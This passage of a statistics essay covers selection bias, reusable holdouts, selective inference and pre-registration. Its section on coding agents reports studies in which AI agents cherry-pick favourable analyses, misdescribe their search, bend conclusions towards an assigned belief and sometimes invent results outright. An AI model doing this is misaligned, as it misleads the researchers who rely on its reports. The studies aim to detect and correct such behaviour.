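For the last row, she would have to fix a rule in advance for translating her setting, such as "standardise, and read the layer three-quarters of the way through". Rerunning the probe with a new random seed on the same 200 sentences doesn't count as a fresh test, because it reuses the sentences that made the setting look good. The test also needs enough new units. Six new templates with one label each can't give a p-value below 0.05.

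Splitting the data reduces power. Suppose the true accuracy of standardised layer 9 is 0.60. If she had chosen it in advance and tested it on all 200 sentences, she would have needed 113 right answers for p < 0.05, and she would have got them about 86% of the time. If she uses 100 sentences to choose a setting and tests it on the other 100, she needs 59 right answers. She will get them about 62% of the time if she chose standardised layer 9, but with only 100 sentences to guide the choice, she will often choose a worse setting.

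The selection-aware test is not obviously better here. It uses all 200 sentences, but an accuracy of 0.60 gave p = 0.062, so she would need a slightly higher score. A setting with a true accuracy of 0.60 reaches that score a little less than half the time, although the other settings give her extra chances.

Writing new sentences avoids the trade-off and is much easier than recruiting new patients. She needs roughly 150 new sentences for an 80% chance of detecting the effect if the true accuracy is 0.60. But 0.60 was the best of 48 scores, so it is probably too high. If the true accuracy is 0.57, she needs roughly 310 sentences, and using only 150 would leave a good chance of missing a real effect.

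### How repeated use spoils a held-out set

Held-out data are independent of the search only for the first test. If the researcher dislikes the result, adjusts the probe and tests again on the same held-out sentences, those sentences become part of the search. She can easily correct for the number of tests if she listed all the analyses beforehand. Correction is much harder when each analysis depends on the scores of earlier ones.

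*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who seems careful. She has 20,000 examples, half for training and half held out. Each example consists of 10,000 random numbers and a coin-flip label, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. She keeps a variable only if its correlation with the label has the same sign in both halves and is more than one standard deviation from zero in each. She then predicts the label from the sum of up to 500 surviving variables, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation. Her classifier scores over 63% on the held-out half.

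About 500 of the 10,000 variables pass the check by luck. In the held-out half, each of these is shifted towards the right label by about 0.015 of its standard deviation. That is negligible for one variable, but the sum of 500 is shifted by about 7.6, with a standard deviation of about 22, which is enough for 63% accuracy. Although she used the held-out data only to confirm what she had found in training, doing so biased the accuracy she measured on them.

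Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the held-out data.

1. The analyst submits a quantity to average, such as whether a classifier gets an example right.
2. The algorithm computes the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in the experiment, plus some random noise), it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
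4. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the same simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When the researchers gave 20 of the variables a real relationship with the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

The proof allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size. It also requires that the examples be independent draws from one distribution, that the answer to each question be an average of a bounded score, and that nobody look at the held-out data except through the algorithm. Sentences that share templates break the independence assumption.

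The guarantee also requires far more data than the probe researcher has. With the constants in the theorem, even the smallest budget would require about five million held-out sentences to answer 48 questions to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. For 48 settings fixed in advance, a standard bound requires about 1,500 sentences. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant to be applied directly, and they used looser ones in their simulation. The simulation is therefore evidence that the method can work outside the range the theorem covers.

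A simpler argument in the same paper is more useful for small samples. Suppose the researcher has run three tests on the held-out set and seen only a yes or no from each. There are $2^3 = 8$ possible sequences of answers, so she could have reached at most eight different analyses. Multiplying her next p-value by 8 corrects for all of them, including the ones she never ran, so a p-value of 0.004 becomes 0.032.

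This works only if she never saw the scores. An accuracy on 200 sentences can take 201 values, so three scores could have led her to any of more than eight million analyses, which makes the correction useless. Someone who expects to reuse a held-out set should therefore have a colleague or a script report only "passed" or "failed". *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a mechanism that likewise returns only yes or no, which lets it handle a wider class of hypotheses than Thresholdout. Researchers would explore on other data, then use the mechanism to confirm their findings before publication.

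### Correcting for the fact that a result was selected

If no new data are available, the researcher can sometimes calculate how the selection changed the null distribution. Suppose someone reports a result only when its z-score exceeds 1.645, the one-sided 5% threshold, and we read a paper with z = 2.2. The ordinary p-value is 0.014. But we would never have seen a z-score below 1.645, so we should compare 2.2 only with the null results that could have reached us:

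$$P(Z \ge 2.2 \mid Z > 1.645) = \frac{P(Z \ge 2.2)}{P(Z > 1.645)} = \frac{0.014}{0.05} = 0.28.$$

The numerator is $P(Z \ge 2.2)$ because any score of at least 2.2 also exceeds 1.645. When there is no effect, 28% of the reported results are at least this large, so 2.2 is weak evidence. For a conditional p-value of 0.05, the ordinary p-value would have to be 0.0025, which corresponds to a z-score of 2.81.

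Conditional selective inference extends this calculation to more complicated selection rules. The researcher works out which datasets would have led to the same choice, then asks how extreme her result is among those datasets alone.

For the probe, the chosen setting had to beat the runner-up, which scored 0.58. If the 48 scores were independent, the conditional p-value would be the probability of scoring at least 0.60 by chance, divided by the probability of beating 0.58. This gives 0.2 to 0.3, depending on how she treats ties, compared with 0.13 for the best of 48 independent settings. The conditional test gives large p-values for narrow wins because it doesn't account for how high the winner had to score to beat the others. If the scores were correlated, she would also need to know their joint distribution, which is a good reason to prefer shuffling when she can repeat the search.

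### Testing the regions a network highlights

Ichiro Takeuchi and colleagues have applied conditional selective inference to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. A doctor might take a highlighted patch of a brain scan as evidence of a tumour. But the patch was selected using that scan, so testing it on the same scan is biased towards finding a difference.

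Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, compare the average brightness of the highlighted region with that of the same region in a healthy reference scan. They then imagine varying this one difference, $Z$, while keeping everything else about the two scans fixed. For some values of $Z$, the network would highlight exactly the same region, and for others it would highlight a different one. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of values that give the same region, the p-value is

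$$p = P(|Z| \ge |z_{\text{obs}}| \mid Z \in \mathcal{Z}).$$

If $\mathcal{Z}$ contained every value above 1.645 and nothing else, and $Z$ were standard normal, this would be the calculation for z = 2.2.

Finding $\mathcal{Z}$ is the difficult part. Miwa and colleagues restrict the method to networks made of piecewise linear operations, which include most of the basic operations in image-recognition networks. Each pixel's saliency is then a piecewise linear function of $Z$, so an algorithm can solve for the exact values of $Z$ at which a pixel enters or leaves the region.

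The attention maps of vision transformers, which show how strongly the network weighs each part of an image, follow curves instead. In *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024) therefore evaluate the map at many values of $Z$, taking smaller steps where a pixel is close to the threshold. They prove that the error shrinks as the steps do, but the proof needs a bound on how fast the map can change. In practice, they estimate that bound with rules of thumb. They compare the highlighted region with the rest of the same image rather than a reference image.

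Both studies simulated 1,000 images of pure noise for each of several image sizes. The selective tests kept false positives at the 5% level, but the naive test did not. In the attention study, a permutation test also failed to do so, as permutation tests will if they don't repeat the selection on every shuffle.

Bonferroni's correction also controlled the error rate, but it greatly reduced power. An image with 256 pixels has $2^{256}$ possible regions, about $10^{77}$, so a region would need a z-score of about 19 to pass a correction for all of them. The selective tests detected more real regions than Bonferroni in every simulation. Miwa and colleagues' test also did better than a simpler selective test, which loses power because it fixes more than the selected region and so rules out relevant comparisons.

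On scans without tumours, the naive test often gave p-values near zero. For one such scan the selective p-value was 0.43, and for Shiraishi and colleagues' example it was 0.80. On scans with tumours, the selective p-values in the examples were below 0.002. These are individual examples, so the simulations are better evidence about error rates.

The method requires the noise in the image to follow a normal distribution, with a covariance that the researcher knows or can estimate from independent images. The simulated images had at most 4,096 pixels, and Shiraishi and colleagues warn that their rules of thumb may fail for more complex transformers. A significant result shows only that the region's average brightness is different, not that the region is a tumour or that the network's classification depended on it.

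*Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) later extended the idea to graph neural networks, and *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026) extended it to pathology, accounting for the choice of both the highlighted image patch and the reference patch. The pathology paper tests its method on synthetic data and on images based on handwritten digits, and leaves modern foundation models to future work.

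The calculation requires an exact rule for the selection, including the saliency method and the threshold, so it cannot correct for a choice made by eye. If a researcher tried four saliency methods and kept the one with the most convincing patch, the p-value would correct for using the network to select the region, but not for her choice of method.

### Registering a plan for data that already exist

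Thomas and colleagues point out that the protection of pre-registration depends on the data not existing when the researcher commits to the plan. A psychologist can register a plan before recruiting participants. But someone who studies a released language model with a public dataset could run all 48 settings first and then register the one that gave the best result, and the timestamp on the plan wouldn't reveal that she had already seen the results.

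A plan registered on existing data still makes later changes visible, and an honest researcher can use the plan to disclose what she already knew, as Mahale did in the circuit study.

Registration is much stronger if the probe researcher also uses fresh data. She could register standardised layer 9, the test and the number of sentences, then ask a colleague to write new templates. Readers would then know that she made the choice before the data existed, and her half-remembered experiments would no longer affect the p-value.

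### Registering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues propose another source of fresh data for studies that use language models to label texts. The researcher chooses a prompt and settings using current models, registers them with rules for which future models are eligible, and runs the final analysis on the first eligible model released. She can't have tuned the prompt to that model because it didn't exist when she chose the prompt.

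The rules have to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies. They might name the model families and set a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score and a limit on unusable answers. The plan should also cover what happens if a company launches a new family, since otherwise the researcher could still choose which model to use.

As reported earlier, about 73% of the combinations of prompt and settings that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next. That figure comes mostly from models that already existed, so Thomas and colleagues also applied their own protocol to a new one. They registered the protocol on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the preceding model, GPT 5.4, only one did so on Grok 4.20.

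GPT 5.4 was not on the registered list of pilot models because it had only recently come out. The conclusion is the same if we start from GPT 5.3 Chat instead. Five combinations produced a false effect on that model, and none of them did so on Grok 4.20.

The protocol held up reasonably well against a researcher trying to beat it. If she registered the combination with the largest false effect on the current model, or the one that had most often produced a false effect on the models released so far, at least 60% of the false effects disappeared. If she used only one company's models, at least half disappeared, although those samples were small. Real effects survived on the next model about as often as they did when the researchers measured the same model again, so the protocol did not detectably reduce power. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

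Researchers who wait for a better model still need to register a plan. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false effect with at least one of the 11 combinations, so a researcher free to try every combination on any of those four would have found one.

The evidence is weaker for effects that would pass a conventional test. In the diet task, Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect at 53% or above, but a one-sided test on 100 pairs requires 59% for significance. Only two of the 44 false effects in that task reached 59%, and neither did so again on the next model. Two cases are too few to estimate how often a significant false result would carry over.

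It is also hard to tell which combinations are likely to carry over. Of the 12 diet effects that carried over, 5 came from prompts with labelled examples and 5 from a setting that limits the model to its most likely words. But the researchers used that setting at temperature zero, where a model should already choose its most likely word, so the limit should make almost no difference. The same prompt at the same temperature without the limit produced 5 false effects, none of which carried over. Much of the difference between the two combinations is therefore probably noise.

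The protocol also leaves the texts unchanged. If the researcher picked a set of reviews that happens to favour her hypothesis, the next model will label the same reviews, and its labels may well show the same pattern. The protocol also won't remove the effect of a prompt that pushes every model's labels in the same direction.

Finally, the protocol suits studies that use the model as a measuring instrument. Whether the reviews from 2020 were written by AI doesn't depend on which model reads them, so a new model can check the answer. The probe researcher, however, is studying the model itself. If the next model fails her test, the first may still represent past events at layer 9. If the next model passes, she has learned something about that model, but her original result is still affected by selection. New sentences test a claim about one model better than a new model does.

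### Choosing a method

The methods differ mainly in how much of the search the researcher must be able to describe. Testing on fresh data requires no description of the search, so it is the safest choice after an informal search.

| Method | What it needs | What it protects against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-aware permutation test | Code for the whole search and exchangeable units | Luck in every step that the code repeats | Choices by eye, from memory or from earlier papers |
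| One test on fresh data | A frozen analysis and new data that match the claim | All earlier selection, recorded or not | Flaws that the old and new data share, and real effects when the new sample is small |
| Reusable holdout | A large independent sample that nobody inspects directly | Overfitting over many rounds of analysis | Clustered data, and any question after the budget runs out |
| Conditional selective inference | An exact selection rule and a known noise distribution | The selection that the rule describes | Choices made before the rule, such as the saliency method |
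| Pre-registration on existing data | A dated public plan | Unreported changes after that date | Anything the researcher tried beforehand |
| Pre-registration for the next model | Precise eligibility rules and a short wait | Prompts and settings tuned to current models | Biases that models share, a lucky choice of texts, and claims about one particular model |

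## When an AI agent chooses the analysis

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes and runs code, and looks at the results before deciding what to do next. Suppose the probe researcher gives an agent her activations and asks for the best evidence that the model represents past events. The agent may try dozens of probes and describe only one in its report. But she can rerun the agent's search, which she could not do with a person's informal one. She can reset the agent and give it the same instructions with altered data, so she can repeat even the kind of judgement that a person makes by eye.

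Agents also make it much faster and cheaper to search through many analyses. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had each of their agents fit 100 statistical models and choose one to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Gunsilius and colleagues cite an early-2026 survey in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents.

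### Significant results where there is no effect

To measure how often agents produce false findings, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, measured after 6 and 12 months. In the prompt, they told the agent that a team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, and asked it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

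Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result on 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88% and GPT-6-Luna on 98%. The best of 18 independent tests would be significant only 60% of the time, so GPT-6-Luna was probably also varying the regression or the participants it included.

The individual analyses were sound, and the false findings came from how Luna chose among them. The researchers took programs that Luna had written for a version of this trial and ran them on new datasets with no effects. The programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about as often as they should.

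### How a preference for small p-values distorts them

Suppose there is no effect, so the p-value $p$ of some analysis is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent computes $p$ and reports that analysis with probability $1-p$. Otherwise it reports a different one. The agent reports this analysis 99% of the time when $p = 0.01$, 10% of the time when $p = 0.90$, and half the time overall.

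Among the datasets where the agent reports the analysis, the probability of a p-value of $u$ or less is

$$\frac{\int_0^u (1-t)\,dt}{1/2} = 2u - u^2.$$

For $u = 0.05$ this is 0.0975, so a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 9.75% of the time. Replacing each reported $p$ with $2p - p^2$ corrects the false positive rate. For example, a reported 0.03 becomes 0.059.

The same correction works for any pattern of selection. If $q$ is the chosen analysis and $p_q$ is its p-value, the selection multiplier is

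$$\lambda(u) = \frac{P(\text{agent picks } q \mid p_q \le u)}{P(\text{agent picks } q)},$$

and the corrected p-value is $p \times \lambda(p)$. In the example, the agent picks the analysis with probability $1 - u/2$ when its p-value is at most $u$, and with probability 1/2 overall. The multiplier is therefore $2 - u$, which gives $2u - u^2$ again.

If an agent would have reported the same analysis whatever the result, the p-value needs no correction (its multiplier is 1), however many other analyses the agent tried.

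### Estimating the multiplier by replay

Nobody can write down a real agent's selection rule, so Gunsilius and colleagues estimate the multiplier by running the agent again.

1. Run the agent on the full dataset and save the code for the analysis it reports.
2. Draw smaller datasets from the real one, without repeating any observation.
3. Run the saved code on each. Put the datasets where the p-value is no larger than the original one in a "favourable" group and the others in a second group.
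4. Reset the agent and run it on datasets from both groups with the original prompt.
5. Have each new run state its statistical model and null hypothesis. Then show it the original run's statement and ask whether the two match.

Let $a_1$ be the share of replays that choose the original analysis in the favourable group, and $a_0$ the share in the other group. If the null hypothesis were true, a fraction $p$ of datasets would be favourable, so the corrected p-value is

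$$\frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}.$$

The team applied this to the question of whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. They gave Luna survey data from 154,921 people in 46 countries, and a fictional researcher at a pro-immigration think tank asked it for "the most compelling finding". Luna ran one regression for each of six welfare questions and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate". In that regression, people in countries with a larger immigrant population were less likely to say that government should support the unemployed (p = 0.0123).

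Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable replays but in only 32 of 500 others, although it had described its search as "a breadth check, not a result-driven decision". These rates, $a_1 = 0.158$ and $a_0 = 0.064$, give a multiplier of 2.42, which raises the p-value to 0.030. The result stays significant, even allowing for the limited number of replays.

The second application used the survey of 410 fast-food restaurants from Card and Krueger's 1994 minimum-wage study. Luna reported that a higher minimum wage had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). It chose that analysis in 12.6% of favourable replays and 7.2% of the others, which raises the p-value to 0.043. The upper confidence bound on that p-value is 0.052, so the team's test no longer rejects the null hypothesis.

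Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1 on the same data. It produced about 30 results and did not lead with the one with the smallest p-value. It mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in 18.7% of its logs, so recall of that paper may have influenced its analysis, but the multiplier was still only 1.01 after the researchers disguised the data. The same model reported significant results on 74% of the simulated trials, so its result here doesn't mean it can be trusted elsewhere.

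### Error rates and power after correction

The researchers also tested the correction by having Luna analyze data from three published studies. They shuffled the treatment in two of the studies and added a made-up treatment to the third, so the treatment had no true effect in any of them.

| Data with no effect | Datasets | Significant before correction | Significant after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated employment programme | 99 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
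| Workplace wellness programme | 34 | 100% | 8.8% |
| Financial information for mothers | 34 | 97.1% | 0% |
| Ethical purchasing | 34 | 94.1% | 8.8% |

The improvement is very large, but the evidence that the error rate is close to 5% is weaker. The 5.1% comes from 5 of 99 datasets, so the true rate could be twice as high. For 19 of the 99, no replay chose the original analysis, so the researchers could not apply the correction and counted the result as not significant. This rule is reasonable, but the error rate is low partly because those 19 datasets could not count as errors.

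They also simulated programmes that raised employment by 6.2 or 9.6 percentage points, to see how often each test would detect the effect.

| Test | 6.2 points | 9.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Employment regression chosen in advance | 78.8% | 99.0% |
| Luna's chosen analysis on new data | 67.9% | 98.0% |
| Luna's chosen analysis after replay correction | 49.5% | 87.9% |

A fresh sample of the same size is therefore better than the replay correction when a researcher can get one. The correction is more useful for data like the restaurant survey, which nobody can collect again.

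Replaying the agent is the main cost. The tests in the first table used 240 or 640 replays per dataset, and the restaurant application used 3,000. At the price Miao and colleagues paid per run, 640 replays would cost about $1,100 and 3,000 would cost about $5,000, although their models and tasks were different. Running the saved code costs much less, since Luna sometimes took 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the code took to run. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore sort the datasets before replaying the agent. They also use a small pilot to decide how many replays each group needs, which cut the total number of replays by a factor of three to five.

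### What the correction assumes

The method estimates the multiplier on small datasets and applies it to the full one, so the agent's selection behaviour must be stable across sample sizes. The agent may choose an analysis because of an effect that is just visible in 2,000 people but disappears in a sample of 200. The replays would then miss some of the selection, and running more of them wouldn't help. The theory also requires each subsample to be a tiny fraction of the data, but the subsamples in the two applications contained more than a third of the countries and restaurants.

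The agent must also choose the original analysis often enough for the researcher to estimate how often it does so. An open request to "find me something interesting" makes this less likely than a narrow question does.

A third assumption is that the agent's code is correct and that it reports its model and null hypothesis faithfully. The agent doesn't have to be honest about its motives, and Luna's description of its search as a breadth check didn't harm the correction. But if the agent wrongly says that two analyses match, the multiplier will be wrong. For the restaurant data, the team had a stronger model check Luna's matches.

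Finally, the replayed datasets have to look genuine. In early experiments, agents noticed that the sample size in the documentation didn't match the data and spent time trying to reconcile the two. The researchers then changed the documentation for every replay. They also avoided the ordinary bootstrap, because an agent might notice the repeated observations and behave differently.

### Replaying on shuffled data instead

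A selection-aware permutation test would also rerun the agent, but on shuffled data, and compare the original p-value with the ones the agent reports on those reruns. This works even if the agent chooses a different analysis every time, so it would have produced a result for the 19 datasets where the replay correction couldn't.

However, shuffling who received the employment programme tests a different hypothesis, because it removes the programme's effect on every outcome at once. If the agent reports an effect on health and the test rejects the null, the researcher can conclude that the programme affected something, but not necessarily health. The replay correction leaves the other effects in place and tests only the reported one.

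Shuffling also requires exchangeable units. Random assignment of the programme makes this straightforward, but immigrants were not randomly assigned to countries. Shuffling immigration levels among the 46 countries would also destroy the relationship between immigration and income or other national characteristics, which could change how the agent searches.

### Why an agent's own correction isn't enough

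Agents sometimes correct their p-values for the number of tests they ran. On the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 regressions and applied Holm's method, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The replay correction raised it only to 0.053.

Holm's method is valid if the list of tests is fixed in advance and includes everything the agent might report on any dataset. Sol counted only the tests it ran. In reruns on smaller samples, the number of tests ranged from 6 to 194, and in 25% to 36% of the reruns the chosen analysis wasn't among the original 26. For this reason, Gelman and Loken object to counting only the analyses that someone ran. But a list long enough to be valid would have made the correction useless, because multiplying a p-value of 0.027 by 38 or more gives a corrected value of 1, the maximum.

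Agents also apply these corrections inconsistently. In the simulated trials, Luna corrected 58% of its significant findings, while the other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs. None of the four used the corrected value as the p-value of its headline finding. Depending on the agent, 31% to 85% of significant reports opened without any concrete reason to doubt the result, and a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would often have missed the correction.

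### Can a stated belief change the result?

Agents in the simulated trials were asked for a compelling finding. Miao and colleagues instead gave agents a belief and told them to analyse the data rigorously. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four questions, with 20 agents for each of two opposing beliefs. On the immigration question, agents told that they favoured immigration tended to report positive effects on welfare support, while agents told that they opposed it tended to report negative ones. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views that analysed the same survey.

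The gap was close to zero in the first of ten rounds of modelling, grew as the agents explored, and widened again when they chose which model to report. Two agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical negative estimates. One treated its estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support, while the other attributed its estimate to differences between countries and added controls.

Reviewing the reports didn't reveal the problem. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 analyses, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so these results are only moderate evidence that the analyses were good. The results are stronger evidence that a reader can't detect selection from a description of the final model.

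Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration question but found that assigning the agents a belief barely changed their estimates. They ran Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT 5.5) 20 times each per prompt. When told that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, the agents changed some of their methods, but each agent's average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

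The researchers then told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The share of Claude's estimates that were significant and negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the share of its runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. For Codex, that share rose only from 15% to 25%.

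Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias lies in interpretation, not estimation. Their measure of estimation can't fully support this, because it averages all the models in a run. Someone who fits 50 models and reports only the most favourable gets the same average as someone who reports all 50. The change in Claude's verdicts could therefore come from ordinary selection among its estimates.

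They also attribute the change mainly to runs that omitted a rule for deciding whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. Their counts suggest this is at most part of the explanation. The number of plans without a rule rose only from 9 of 20 under the ordinary prompt to 12 of 20 under the confirmatory one. Of the plans that did state a rule, none of the 11 under the ordinary prompt led to support, while at least 6 of the 8 under the confirmatory prompt did. A written rule doesn't help much if the agent can choose a lenient one or ignore it.

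### Why the studies disagree

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) helps separate the effect of a belief from that of an instruction. The researchers ran 4,946 analyses with four models, two from Claude's 4.5 generation and two from the Qwen3 family. The agents studied red cards in football, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and television news and political views. The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate for each question, so the agents couldn't disagree by estimating different things.

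Telling agents to search for supporting analyses had a large effect on their conclusions, while describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had only a modest one. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical prompt and the strongest request for confirmation.

| Study | Prompt | Agents | Effect |
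|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | A belief | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Opposing estimates |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | A belief | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.5 | No detectable change in estimates or verdicts |
| Bertran and colleagues | A belief | Claude 4.5 and Qwen3 models | Modest change in verdicts |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Select supporting results | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.5 | Large change in Claude's verdicts, small change in Codex's |
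| Bertran and colleagues | Search for support | Claude 4.5 and Qwen3 models | Large change in verdicts |
| Gunsilius and colleagues | Find something compelling | Claude 5.5 and GPT-6 models | 54–98% significant with no true effect |

Differences between models explain some of the disagreement about whether assigned beliefs affect an agent's results. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with Miao and colleagues' prompts and corrected data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 again produced opposing results, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief. However, GPT-6-Luna found significance in 97 of 99 simulated trials with no effect, so a model that resists one kind of prompt can still be swayed by another.

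The task and the measurement probably matter too. Miao and colleagues made every agent fit 100 models and pick one, which gave a belief many chances to influence the result, and they compared the picks to detect that influence. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all models, which would miss part of the same effect.

### Recording the path

An agent can leave a much better record of its search than a person's memory provides, if the researcher saves every command and its output, along with the prompt, model version and starting files. Saved scripts alone would have omitted early exploration in the restaurant application, where 97.9% of the replayed agents ran an analysis before writing any script. Even this record can be incomplete, because the GPT models return only summaries of their reasoning, and much of the comparison between results may take place in the reasoning itself.

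A full log can also reveal invented results. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found confident reports whose results were entirely made up, so they gave an AI auditor the whole transcript of each run, including the code and its output. The auditor rejected 23% of the runs in which agents received a neutral prompt and 57% of those in which they received the strongest request for confirmation. Rejecting these runs narrowed the differences between prompts but didn't remove them. The strongest prompt also included an instruction not to mention in the report that the exercise was a stress test. This is a good reason to publish prompts alongside code and data, as the researchers recommend.

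Miao and colleagues use their logs to calculate an m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that agents tried on the same data. If 1% of those analyses gave a result at least as high as the reported one, the two-sided m-value is 0.02. They spent about $100 to collect agents' analyses of the immigration question, of which 4,392 passed review. Of the results human teams had reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses from the same distribution as the agents. That could indicate selective reporting, but people may also analyse data differently from agents. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods the agents never tried.

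An m-value can't replace a corrected p-value. Luna's finding about support for the unemployed had an m-value of 0.23, because many other analyses also gave strongly negative results. Yet the replays showed that Luna was more than twice as likely to choose that analysis when it looked favourable. The m-value also depends on the agents and prompts in the comparison, so adding agents with extreme beliefs can make an extreme result look ordinary.

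### An agent searching for a probe

None of these four studies tested an agent on interpreting a neural network. Their data came mostly from surveys, health research and experiments on people, so the error rates may be quite different for an agent that chooses layers and probes.

The replay correction would work poorly for the probe researcher because she would have to subsample whole templates. She has only six, so a small fraction of them would be less than one template. She could instead write more templates and run the agent on shuffled labels. At $1.68 a run, 199 shuffles would cost about $330.

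She would have to hide the sentences from the agent, though. If it could read "Anna walked home" next to a label that says the event isn't in the past, it could detect the wrong label and might search differently. With only activations and labels, it would have no such clue, and the shuffled runs would be a fair comparison for the real one.

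## Matching the claim to the test

The probe researcher's p-value of 0.062 is evidence only about whether any of her 48 settings carries information about the concept. She may want to claim instead that layer 9 is the important one, or that a larger model represents the concept better, but this test can't support either claim, however small its p-value.

### "Some layer encodes the concept"

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among a set of tests. Weak control means keeping this rate at or below 5% when every null hypothesis is true. Weak control is enough for the claim that some layer carries the concept, because that claim is wrong only if no layer does. MaxT and minP both provide weak control.

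Weak control is also enough when all the settings test one hypothesis. Centring and standardising are reversible, so if the unchanged activations at layer 9 carry no information about the labels, neither do the centred or standardised ones. The three null hypotheses are therefore either all true or all false. The 48 analyses of the surgical data nearly fit this case. Their null hypotheses differed, but if one was false and the researchers mistakenly rejected a neighbouring true one, they would still be right that oxygen pressure is related to complications.

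Even a small p-value would support only the claim that a probe can read the concept from at least one layer. Claiming that the model "encodes" the concept would also require a comparison with random networks and an intervention on the model.

### "Layer 9 encodes it"

Once she names layers, some of her claims may be true and others false. Suppose she runs maxT on one setting per layer and, if it is significant, reports every layer with its own p-value below 0.05. When no layer carries the concept, she reports something only 5% of the time, so this procedure has weak control. But if one layer carries it strongly, maxT will nearly always be significant, and each of the other 11 layers then has a 5% chance of a false positive. If those layers were independent, she would wrongly name at least one of them 43% of the time.

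Strong control means that the family-wise error rate is at most 5% whichever null hypotheses are true. The researcher can get it by comparing every setting's score, not just the winner's, with the distribution of the best shuffled score. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* describes the same procedure for scans of the brain's nerve fibres, where each location gets its own corrected p-value. If 211 of the researcher's 999 shuffled sweeps had a best score of at least 0.58, the corrected p-value for standardised layers 8 and 10 would be 0.21.

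These p-values have strong control if the scores satisfy subset pivotality. *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016) defines this to mean that the joint distribution of the statistics for the true null hypotheses does not depend on the distribution of the others. For the probe, a signal at layer 9 must not change the joint distribution of the scores at layers with no signal.

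*Selection of a Model of Cerebral Activity for fMRI Group Data Analysis* (2010) gives a short proof that this is sufficient. Let $M_0$ be the settings that carry no information, $u$ the threshold, and $P_0$ the probability when no setting carries any. Then

$$P\left(\max_{k \in M_0} T_k > u\right) = P_0\left(\max_{k \in M_0} T_k > u\right) \le P_0\left(\max_{\text{all } k} T_k > u\right) \le 0.05.$$

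The left side is the family-wise error rate. The equality follows from subset pivotality, the next step holds because adding settings can't lower a maximum, and the last step follows from how she chose $u$.

As Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011) explain in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, the condition holds in their set-up when each p-value depends only on the labels and on one variable. A probe's score depends only on the labels and one setting's activations, so the condition is reasonable here. It would fail if she scored each layer by how far it departed, in either direction, from the average of the others. A strong signal at a few layers would raise that average, and empty layers would stand out below it. (Meinshausen and colleagues also point out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary.)

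To claim that layer 9 is the best layer, she has to compare it with the other layers, even if its own result is significant. The best standardised probes scored 0.60 at layer 9 and 0.58 at layer 8, a difference of four sentences out of 200. Suppose the two probes disagree on 40 sentences, with layer 9 right on 22 and layer 8 on 18. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 64% of the time. The comparison is also biased towards layer 9, because she picked that layer for its high score.

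*Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) develops a more suitable way to report such results. The researcher reports the set of options that a test can't rule out as the best, instead of a single winner. Her set would certainly include layer 8 and probably most of the middle layers.

### "The effect is this large"

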